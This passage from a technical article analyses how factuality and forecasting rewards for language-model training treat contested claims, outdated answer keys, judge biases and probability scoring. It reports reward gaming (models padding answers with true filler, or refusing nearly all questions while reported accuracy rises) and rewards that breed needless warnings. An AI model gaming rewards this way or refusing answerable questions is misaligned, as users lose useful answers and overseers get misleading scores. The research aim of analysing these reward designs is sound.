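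*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes unsettled claims before training begins. The method samples eight answers to each question from the original model, extracts their claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. Supported claims go on a checklist for that question. Supported and refuted claims together train a small model that scores how likely a claim is to be true. Claims labeled "not enough info" are left out of both the checklist and the small model's training data.

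During training, part of the reward comes from comparing each answer with its checklist, so a contested claim that isn't on the list doesn't affect that part. But the reward also includes the average score the small model gives to all the claims in the answer, and that model was trained without any examples labeled as unsettled. A contested claim raises the average only if it scores higher than the average of the other claims. Li and colleagues also tried a version that scores only the claims missing from the checklist, which would include most contested claims.

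### Giving the claim its own value

A reward can have a separate label for uncertain claims and still penalize them as if they were refuted. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical language model from the Chinese company Baichuan. Its verifier searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The training penalty is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, and both labels count as 1. Only the metric for testing the finished model distinguishes them, counting refuted claims as 1, uncertain claims as 0.5 and supported claims as 0.

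With equal weights, the blood pressure answer starts with a penalty of 0.1, and adding the tablets claim raises the expected penalty to 1.5/11, or 0.136. The claim would be worth adding only if its chance of being supported were above 0.9, a slightly stricter threshold than under FactGRPO.

The rest of the reward is more favorable to the claim. Most of the reward comes from a rubric, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The factual penalty is close to zero for answers that score below 0.75 on the rubric, and it reaches half strength at 0.85 and almost full strength at 0.95. The tablets claim therefore barely lowers the reward for a weak answer and lowers it by up to about 0.036 for a strong one. A single rubric criterion that rewards making a recommendation could offset that loss, so whether the model learns to recommend anything depends on whether the rubric includes one.

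*Baichuan-M3* adopted this gradual penalty because a constant one made the model overly cautious and hurt its medical reasoning. The paper also reports that a model can lower its error rate by adding true but unimportant statements, the same weakness that produces filler under FactGRPO. To prevent this, the reward merges near-duplicate claims and weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. That weighting may not help much against filler, because it compares the claim with the answer rather than the question. An irrelevant statement that has a sentence to itself would still get a high weight.

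Training with the penalty cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% of the total and uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of health answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. Uncertain claims fell almost as sharply as refuted ones, as one would expect if both were penalized equally. The team's definition of uncertain covers both insufficient evidence and ambiguity, so the figures don't show how many of the uncertain claims that disappeared were made up and how many were reasonable statements about open questions.

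*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does use a middle value in training. It uses a verifier to score how well the evidence supports each claim, then converts the score to a scale from −1 for refuted to 1 for supported, with 0 for neutral. The factual reward is the average over all claims, so a neutral claim can still change it. The blood pressure answer starts at 0.9, and adding the tablets claim, which has an expected score of 0.2 (0.5 minus 0.3), lowers the average to 0.836. If the evidence refutes most of an answer's claims, the average is negative and a neutral claim raises it.

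They also give a low weight to verdicts that don't seem to depend on the evidence. To check this, the program removes the sentences most relevant to a claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the first verdict probably didn't depend on those sentences. In a pilot test with three verifiers, verdicts that changed more when the evidence was removed were more often correct. When a verdict has a low weight, training reinforces or discourages the words that express the claim mainly according to how well the whole answer did.

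A score of 0 is sensible for a claim about which the search found nothing. But the same score could also mean that the search found good evidence on both sides, so it is less clear how the design treats disputed claims. The factual training questions had known answers and came with Wikipedia passages, so few of their claims would have been contested.

A third label is also useful only if verifiers choose it. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to choose among "support", "refute" and "not enough info", and found that larger models tend to avoid "not enough info" because they are more confident. Their reward could counter this tendency. A correct label earns 2 points, but a correct "support" or "refute" earns only 1 if the verifier found more than half of the relevant evidence but not all of it. A correct "not enough info" earns 2 regardless of how much evidence was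 found. A verifier with more than half of the evidence but not all of it, choosing between "support" and "not enough info", therefore gets a higher expected reward from "not enough info" if that label has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

He and colleagues also removed about 30% of their examples, keeping only those on which GPT-4o chose exactly the right label and evidence. This made the training data cleaner, but it probably removed many of the claims a verifier most needs to practice on.

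### Penalizing only contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes the simplest rule, a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program retrieves documents related to the answer, and a verifier checks only whether they contradict it. The whole answer earns 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. The paper counts an answer as correct only if evidence supports all the information in it, so the reward is a looser proxy for correctness.

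A claim receives no penalty when the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. This protects true statements that the search missed, such as the enzyme range in the medical dataset. It also protects invented details that nobody has written about. The side-effects claim, about what matters to this particular patient, would also go unpenalized because no web page discusses the patient's preferences.

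Contested claims do much worse, because published sources contradict them. The tablets claim alone reduces the chance of any reward from 1 to 0.7. If an answer makes three contested claims, each with an independent 0.3 chance of meeting a contrary source, it keeps its reward with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If all three claims concern the same dispute, one European guideline might contradict all of them or none, and the chance of keeping the reward would be closer to 0.7.

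Better search makes this problem worse. Reading more pages rarely turns up a contradiction of a true, uncontroversial claim, but when a claim is contested, it makes finding a page that takes the other side more likely. With a thorough enough search, the model would almost always lose its reward for giving one side's advice. It could keep the reward by describing the dispute, since "US guidance recommends tablets here, while European guidance usually recommends waiting" contradicts neither guideline. This is an advantage of the rule, although the person still doesn't learn what to do.

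The reward covers the whole answer, so the first mistake brings it to zero and later mistakes can't lower it further. Adding a claim never raises the reward, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages very short answers.

### Paying the model not to answer

Some reward designs for short questions give points for declining to answer. Under KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues studied, a correct answer earns 2, an incorrect one loses 1, and an explicit refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns only if *p* is greater than two thirds. KnowRL also gives a wrong answer partial credit for true statements in its reasoning. If that credit were worth 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.6.

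A contested question has no single right answer, so an answer key would have to contain one side's answer. A model with a 0.5 chance of matching it earns 0.5 on average by answering and 1 by refusing. The model would learn to say "I don't know" when someone asks whether to start taking tablets, even though it may know the guidelines on both sides well.

Training can make a model refuse far more often than its designer intends. In four of the researchers' KnowRL runs, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the end. In a fifth run, which used the paper's published settings and first trained the model on example answers, it refused only about 0.2%. The reward was essentially the same, so the reward formula alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses. But the model that KnowRL's developers released refused 93.0% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10.2% before training, and its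 correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the metric ignores refused questions.

### The same claim under each rule

The table shows the factual part of each reward for the blood pressure answer, first without the tablets claim and then with it. The Baichuan-M3 and FARCA rows treat all claims as equally important and all verdicts as equally reliable.

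| Treatment of unsettled claims | Without | With | When adding the claim pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (FactGRPO) | 0.818 | 0.792 | Chance of support above 0.82 |
| Not extracted (VeriScore) | 0.818 | 0.818 | Never, but it costs nothing |
| Same penalty as refuted (Baichuan-M3, training) | −0.100 | −0.136 | Chance of support above 0.90 |
| Half the penalty (Baichuan-M3, testing) | −0.050 | −0.082 | Expected penalty below 0.05 |
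| Zero on a scale from −1 to 1 (FARCA) | 0.900 | 0.836 | Chance of support exceeds chance of refutation by more than 0.90 |
| Free unless contradicted (binary reward) | 1.000 | 0.700 | Never |

The scales differ, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable, but the claim lowers the reward wherever it counts. Halving the penalty for uncertain claims barely reduces the tablets claim's expected penalty, because most of that comes from the 30% chance of a contradiction. Changing the value of the third label won't bring contested advice back into answers if the verifier often gives such advice one of the other two labels.

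None of these formulas includes how useful the claim is to the person asking. A designer who wants the model to give a recommendation has to reward that separately, for example through a rubric, and by more than the factual part of the reward subtracts.

### What training with these rewards has achieved

The arithmetic shows which way a reward pushes a model, but not how far the model moves. Amatya and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by reproducing five methods for making models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, but could not reproduce the full published results of any of them. They then trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts requiring long answers.

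None of the five significantly beat the untrained model, apart from two small exceptions on long answers. FAITH had a higher share of relevant, supported claims on biographies, but only because its answers had become so short that they averaged 0.4 supported claims each. After the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a combined score that runs from 0 to 1, but this gain was no longer significant when they slightly changed the number of claims that counts as a full answer.

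On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 41.6% correctly, compared with 23.1% for FactGRPO and 17.0% for FAITH. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, FactGRPO's refusals fell from 81.2% to 41.4%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.1% to 8.9%. Nearly all of the change on SimpleQA was already present after the earlier stage, in which the model imitates example answers, before the reward had any influence. The reward therefore explains little of it, although the formula does favor guessing, since an answer with no claims earns nothing and any guess has a positive expected reward. FAITH's very short answers were also mostly present before the reward had any influence.

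The study's findings are limited because the researchers trained each method once on the common benchmark and ran FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount. A longer run might have produced the published gains, or more filler.

*Only Say What You Know* reports somewhat more favorable results. It compares a reward based on VeriScore with the binary reward on five sets of long-answer prompts, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of supported claims with their number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1 with the binary one. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it fell slightly, from 60.6 to 59.9 with the VeriScore reward and to 59.7 with the binary one. The two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other on all four models, although they treat unsettled claims very differently.

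That similarity is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. VeriScore also scored the answers, so a claim that the search couldn't settle counted against an answer whichever reward had trained the model. If one model had learned to give useful but contested advice and the other to leave it out, this score would have favored the second.

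## Facts that change over time

The blood pressure conversation included the claim that US guidance advises drugs at a ten-year risk of 10% or more. That was true until August 2025, when the threshold fell to 7.5%. Storing dates in the answer key solves part of the problem, but outdated information can still affect the reward through the verifier's search results and the model judge's memory.

### Keys with dates

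An ordinary answer key stores a question and an answer. A dated key also stores the date from which the answer is valid and the date on which it stops being valid, and it leaves the second date blank while the answer still holds. For the US threshold it would have two rows:

| Answer | Valid from | Valid to |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, older calculator | 2017 | August 2025 |
| 7.5%, newer calculator | August 2025 | |

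The marking program also needs the date the question asks about and the date the model wrote the answer. For "What was the threshold in 2020?", the first date is 2020, no matter when somebody asks. If the question names no date, the program uses the date of the answer, because a sentence in the present tense is about the day it was written. Training sets reuse questions for years, so a question that a user typed in 2024 may get a new answer in October 2026. The program compares the answer with the row that covers the right date.

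The next table shows the grades for four answers to "What is the threshold?" under three answer keys. The undated key comes from 2019 and contains "10%". The current key contains only the newest answer, "7.5%".

| Answer | Undated key | Current key | Dated key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10%", written in March 2024 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "10%", written in October 2026 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "7.5%", written in October 2026 | Wrong | Right | Right |
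| "10% under the 2017 guideline", written in October 2026 | Right | Wrong | True, but not the current rule |

The current key grades new answers well, but it will become an old undated key when the next guideline comes out. Even today, a verifier that reads the claim of a 10% threshold literally could pass it, because a guideline that advises drugs from 7.5% risk upward also advises them at 10%. The key should therefore store the lowest risk at which the guideline advises drugs.

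Databases have stored facts with start and end dates for decades. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such databases to generate test questions. Each row in its benchmark, TDBench, has a start date and an end date, and a blank end date means that the row is current. The benchmark uses facts that have one answer at any moment, such as who is president of a country. An answer key for medical guidelines would also have to name the issuer, since US and European guidelines are in force at the same time and give different answers.

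Some answers stop being correct without a new answer to replace them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for urothelial (mostly bladder) cancer. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug from its 2025 guideline after the US approval for that use was withdrawn. An answer key that only replaces old answers with new ones has no new answer to store in this case, but a dated key can record when the old answer stopped being valid.

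The answer key also has to store everything that changed. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old version of each recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the revision in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A model graded the answers, though two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model also found a large gap. An answer that gives the threshold as 7.5% on the older calculator would fail in this way, but it would match a key that stores only the number.

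### Old answers in the key

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated the answers in five widely used sets of factual questions had become. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. Their dataset drift score is the share of these questions on which the stored answer differs from the current one. Their evaluation misleading rate, calculated for eight models, is the share on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the stored answer differs.

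| Dataset | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so a smaller share of each full dataset is out of date. One outdated answer in SelfAware names China as the most populous country, but India now has more people. Age doesn't explain the differences well, since TriviaQA is almost two years older than BoolQ and has a much lower percentage of outdated answers.

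The scores are probably somewhat too high. Reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of the searched answers accurate, and a search error usually looks like drift. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest misleading rate on four of the five datasets, had also extracted the current answers from the search results, which may have made them resemble its own answers. Even so, a reward based on these keys would regularly penalize models for being up to date. Rubrics have the same weakness. For example, the criteria that Bergamaschi and colleagues drew from BMJ Best Practice need revising whenever the guidance behind them changes.

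### Old pages in the search

A verifier that reads web pages doesn't rely on stored answers, but the pages it reads can also be old. Training repeats similar searches many times, so designers save money by caching pages, as Baichuan-M3 does. If a page about the 10% threshold was cached in July 2025, it will keep supporting the claim until it leaves the cache.

Old pages can override what a model would otherwise have answered. Each BoolQ question comes with a stored passage, and Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without it. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the old answer key, but with them it matched the old key 12.2 points more often. Verifiers are usually language models too, and they are meant to rely on the page they are given, so an old page could mislead them in the same way.

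Web search helps with current claims but may hurt claims about the past. In a test on amended statutes, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found slightly better answers to questions about dates after October 2014, and attributed this mainly to web search. For example, a search for the 2017 blood pressure guideline would probably return many pages about the 2025 one.

A designer could give the verifier a record of which document replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges then notice that a cited document is no longer in force. They used 48 replacements among the RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher records every replacement. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. For each replacement they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

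- The fault cites the old document for a date after its replacement, so it is wrong.
- The control cites the new document for the same date.
- The date control cites the old document for a date before the new one existed.
- The decoy cites an older document that a newer one has amended without replacing it.

The date control identifies judges that flag anything old. In a pilot, one open 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. The decoy identifies judges that flag a citation whenever they see a newer document on the same subject. A judge got credit for catching a fault only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

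The judges read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents after the researchers had removed any sentence announcing the replacement. In some runs the judges also saw a line from the replacement record. With a complete record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup without a language model would have caught all of them.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the old documents in those 24 cases appeared to be in force. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught.

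| Judge | Both texts, no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with an incomplete record than with none, and this held when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judges made no comment at all on most of the faults they missed. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for three judges but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 decoys with the warning and none without it. All the decoys that judges flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document, so the judges may have treated a close resemblance as a sign of replacement.

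The test covers one collection of technical documents, and its 24 cases are too few to rank the judges. It was easier than training in one respect, because the judges were always given the newer document, while a verifier's search may return only old pages.

### What the judge remembers

An up-to-date answer key and source page may not be enough if the judge relies instead on what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept a candidate that matched the wrong reference.

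Many judges didn't reliably follow the reference they were given when it conflicted with what they believed. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of candidate answers correctly with the original references, but 49.8% when each reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. Accuracy fell most when the candidate agreed with the swapped reference, so the judges were mostly rejecting answers they should have accepted. The drop nearly disappeared when the judge already believed the swapped reference.

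A designer who updates a key from 10% to 7.5% creates the same conflict, since a judge may have seen 10% in many more documents. But the effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because an updated fact looks more like a plausible wrong answer than a random one, and plausible swaps did less harm. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.0% to 89.6% and GPT-5's only from 100% to 99.7%. Judges also accepted swapped references more readily for facts that change quickly. The problem is probably minor for a designer who uses a recent judge and supplies a correct reference.

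A judge without a reference can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of old and new medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the up-to-date answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. The tested models did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the end of each model's training data. A judge may therefore be weak even on guidelines published well before its training data ended.

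Some models know about a change and still answer as if it hadn't happened. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's reform of July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34. Twenty models knew about the reform, giving the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. Yet on plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a month and year to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. For most models, the date helped less in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

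On legal questions, models can err in the opposite direction, favoring the new rule over the old one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) asked models which version of the law applied in Chinese civil judgments from before and after the country adopted its Civil Code. They were right in over 70% of the cases under the new law and in fewer than 25% of those under the old law. Since a model's memory can favor either rule, a judge model needs to be told the relevant date, and the Vietnamese results suggest putting it next to the question.

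Judges may also be less reliable on questions about the past. When a legal expert rescored a sample of answers in *Asking For An Old Friend*, the judge's agreement with the expert was 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement) on questions about the law before an amendment and 0.82 on questions about amendments made after the models' training data ended.

### Ten stale keys in a hundred

Suppose a designer trains a model on 1,000 questions with answer keys from 2024, and 100 of the answers have since changed. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale so that declining to answer is better than a wrong guess. Three models know all the facts but behave differently when a fact has changed.

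| What the model does when a fact has changed | 900 unchanged facts | 100 changed facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 2024 answer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Says "I don't know" | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Gives the current answer | 900 | −100 | 800 |

The reward ranks the outdated model first and the up-to-date one last. The 900 correct answer keys can't offset the 100 outdated ones, because on an unchanged fact the 2024 answer and the current answer are the same. They earn the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. On a changed fact, the outdated key gives the old answer 2 points more than the current one. Updating half of the outdated keys would produce a tie at 900 points. Updating all of them would give the up-to-date model 1,000 points and the outdated one 800.

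A higher share of stale keys can also make a model score better by not answering. If 64% of the keys were stale, as with the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, a model that always gave the current answer would average −0.28 per question, which is worse than if it always said "I don't know."

Rewarding caution creates the opposite error. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 points to any answer that warns its information may be out of date, and that the 900 unchanged facts never change, such as the chemical symbol for gold. A model that warns only about the 100 changeable facts gains 10 extra points, while one that warns about everything gains 100. The reward therefore teaches the model to add warnings even to facts that never change. Each warning does little harm, but people who see one on every answer will probably stop reading them, including the one about the drug threshold.

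Giving no credit for needless caution works only if the answer key is current. The reward in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) gives 2 points for a reply that exactly matches the key, 1 for "No Answer" if the question has no answer, and 0 for "No Answer" if it has one. This discourages a model from dodging easy questions. But if an outdated key still listed the withdrawn cancer drug as the recommended treatment, a model that correctly found no current recommendation for the drug and replied "No Answer" would get 0, while one that named the drug would get 2.

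### Expiry dates and rechecking

The simplest remedy is to give each answer key an expiry date, after which it is not used until somebody checks it. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. A designer could turn these classes into expiry dates. A language model assigned the classes, and its choices matched those of graduate students 76% of the time.

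Expiry dates work better for facts that change on a schedule than for facts that change without warning. The 10% threshold lasted almost eight years. An expiry date every three years from 2017 would have triggered checks in 2020 and 2023 that found no change, and the key would then have been wrong from August 2025 until the check in 2026. Shorter periods would catch changes sooner but require more checks. If expired keys are left out of training until they are checked, the model also gets less practice on the facts that change most.

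Automatic rechecking can do as much harm as good. Suppose a search program found the right answer 90% of the time, and a designer let it overwrite all 1,000 keys in the example. It would correct about 90 of the 100 stale keys but spoil about 90 of the 900 good ones, leaving about 100 wrong keys that would be harder to find than before. Using the search only to flag disagreements would be better. People would then have to check fewer than 200 keys, though they would miss any stale key that the search wrongly confirmed.

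A designer can also store the source of each answer key and recheck all the keys from a source when a new edition appears. This suits guidelines and laws, where one document can change many answers at once. Phan and Nguyen built their Vietnamese answer key from official tables, and a program can rebuild it from later ones. They still found that further changes in 2026 had made four questions about types of administrative unit out of date. The method also depends on somebody noticing the new edition, and Shah and colleagues showed that a gap in such a record can easily go unnoticed.

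### Paying the model to state a date

A designer can reward the model for saying when its answer was true, instead of trying to keep every answer key current. TDBench shows that models often get these dates wrong. Kim and colleagues asked eight models about current facts, such as who is the monarch of Sweden, and required them to give the date on which the fact began. On the questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models named the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date 35.2% of the time, a drop of 21.7 percentage points. More than a third of the correct answers therefore came with a wrong date. On questions about laws, the drop was 42.8 points. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

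A hypothetical reward could give 1 point to an answer that is valid on the date of the question, 0.5 to one that names an earlier date and was valid then, and -1 to one that wasn't valid on the date it names. If an answer names no date, the program uses the day it was written. In October 2026, an undated "7.5%" would earn 1, "10% under the 2017 guideline" would earn 0.5, and an undated "10%" would lose 1.

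Suppose the model remembers the 10% threshold from 2017 and thinks there is a probability *q* that it has changed. A plain "10%" scores 1 − 2*q* on average, while the dated version scores 0.5 for certain, so the dated version is better if *q* is above 0.25. For the symbol for gold, *q* is practically zero, so tying the answer to an earlier date would lower the score by half a point. The scale therefore discourages both omitting a useful date and adding an unnecessary one, without a separate program to decide which facts can change.

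Under this design, "7.5%" and "7.5% since August 2025" earn the same reward, so a model gains nothing by dating a current answer. The designer could add a small bonus for the date, limited to questions whose answer key has more than one row, since those answers have changed at least once. But if a wrong date lost the whole mark, a model that often gets dates wrong would learn to leave them out.

The date stated in an answer also needs checking against the key. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred an answer more often when it was labeled as from 2025 than when it was labeled as from 1950. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges rarely mention the date in their explanations, so a designer who reads them would miss the bias. A reward based on a judge's general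 impression could teach a model to write "as of October 2026" in front of the 2017 threshold. A program that compares the stated date with the rows of a dated key would mark that answer wrong.

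## Forecasts, including forecasts about markets

A dated answer key works for the drug threshold because each date has a correct figure. The claim that share prices will probably be higher in a year has no correct answer to store when the chatbot writes it. A verifier searching in October 2026 can find banks that expect a rise and others that expect a fall, but it can't look up October 2027 prices until that month.

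Even then, a program can't grade the claim as it stands. "Share prices" could mean one index or thousands of companies, and "in a year" could mean any day of autumn 2027. A program could instead check whether the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closes higher on October 7, 2027 than on October 7, 2026. "Probably" also has to become a number, since people use it for anything from 55% to 90%.

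Since one outcome can't show whether, say, 70% was a fair estimate, designers score the stated probability against the outcome over many forecasts.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is:

(*p* − *y*)²

A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so designers put a minus sign in front of the score to use it as a reward.

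Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*. A forecaster who says *p* can expect this score:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The first is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so the honest probability always has the lowest expected loss. The table compares this loss with three other ways to score a forecast of an event whose true chance is 60%. In the right-or-wrong column, a forecast gets 1 point if it was on the correct side of 50%, and a forecast of exactly 50% counts as a yes.

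| Stated chance | Right or wrong (higher is better) | Probability given to what happened (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Minus infinity |

Suppose a model believes an event has a 60% chance of happening. A right-or-wrong reward gives a 60% forecast the same score as a certain one, so the model has no incentive to report its doubts. If the grader accepts only a yes or a no, the reward discourages honesty, because "yes" earns 0.6 on average and "there's a 60% chance" earns nothing. A reward equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome is also highest on average when the model claims certainty. The Brier score favors honesty, with an average penalty of 0.24 for a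 60% forecast and 0.40 for a certain one.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It also favors honesty, so statisticians call it proper, and it punishes confident mistakes much more harshly.

Calibrated probabilities can be uninformative. If 60% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who always says 60% gets a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who splits the same events into two equal groups, and correctly gives one group a 90% chance and the other 30%, gets a better score of 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and knowing which events are more likely. To measure calibration alone, researchers use expected calibration error. They put forecasts into bins, often ten, and average the gap in each bin between the stated probability and how often the events happened.

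### From a question to a reward

Training on outcomes requires a supply of questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. For each question, they drew a random forecast date between the market's opening and its scheduled close. They later added roughly 100,000 questions that their company's software had written. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, use fixed templates to turn data from 72 websites into about 2,000 new questions a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. A language model throws out unsuitable questions, and a program picks 500 of the rest so that no subject dominates.

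The model must then forecast without information from after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such information can leak. The material the model reads can include later news, or the model's original training data may have included the outcome.

Search engines cause the first kind of leak when they misdate an article. Turtel and colleagues gave the model only headlines from before the forecast date. For their test questions, they also had another model, OpenAI's o3, flag news that nobody should have known yet, and they dropped the questions with flagged news. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) excluded every article without a clear publication date.

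The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose that in June a designer collects questions of the form "Will this minister resign by December?" and keeps only those with a known answer. A resignation in April settles the question as "yes", but "no" can't be confirmed until December, so every question kept has the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

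Preventing the second kind of leak requires events newer than the model. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forecasts dated from August 1, 2025 onward to train a model released on July 28. *Future-as-Label* used forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and states that the events came after its model's knowledge cutoff. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Alibaba released the model, Qwen3-32B, in April 2025, after the forecast dates. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about the next day, so neither the news nor the model can contain the answer.

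The model reads its material, reasons and gives a probability. In training, Turtel and colleagues gave any output without a usable number a reward of −1, the same as for claiming 100% certainty about something that didn't happen. An honest forecaster never expects to lose more than 0.25, so the model gains nothing by leaving the number out.

For testing, they used a softer penalty, a loss of 0.25, which treats a missing forecast as 50%. That is reasonable for comparing finished models, but it would be risky in training. A model that forecasts 90% when the true chance is 60% loses 0.33 on average, so under the soft penalty it could improve its reward by giving no forecast instead of learning to forecast 60%.

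Someone or something then has to determine what happened. Polymarket settles its own questions. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model determines the outcome from news published after the forecast date. It never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise without favoring any style of forecasting, and the team discarded events that it couldn't resolve with high confidence. Han and colleagues' program issues questions at 8 p.m. and looks up the answers at 8:30 p.m. the next day. On average, it found no answer for 35.65% of the questions and discarded them. Many of these involved postponed events or late reports, so the model being trained gets less practice on events that don't run to schedule.

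The last step is the reward. The model has written several forecasts for each question, four in each of these three systems, and training favors those that score above the group's average, along with the reasoning that led to them. Two of the systems use the Brier score. *Future-as-Label* uses the log score and limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, because a wrong forecast made with complete certainty would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

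Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, gives the model more practice by reusing each event. The model forecasts the same event on several dates, each time searching the news available on that date. AlphaBet scores all of these forecasts against the same outcome, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. This is legitimate because an honest forecast made three weeks before an event can differ from an honest one made the day before.

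### What this training has achieved

The table gives the Brier scores before and after training. AlphaBet's questions have several possible answers, and its score sums the squared errors across them, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the others.

| Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 Polymarket questions (2025 study) | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
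| 293 Metaculus questions (*Future-as-Label*) | 0.247 | 0.179 | Always 50%: 0.250 |
| 500 generated questions (*Future-as-Label*) | 0.243 | 0.198 | Always 50%: 0.250 |
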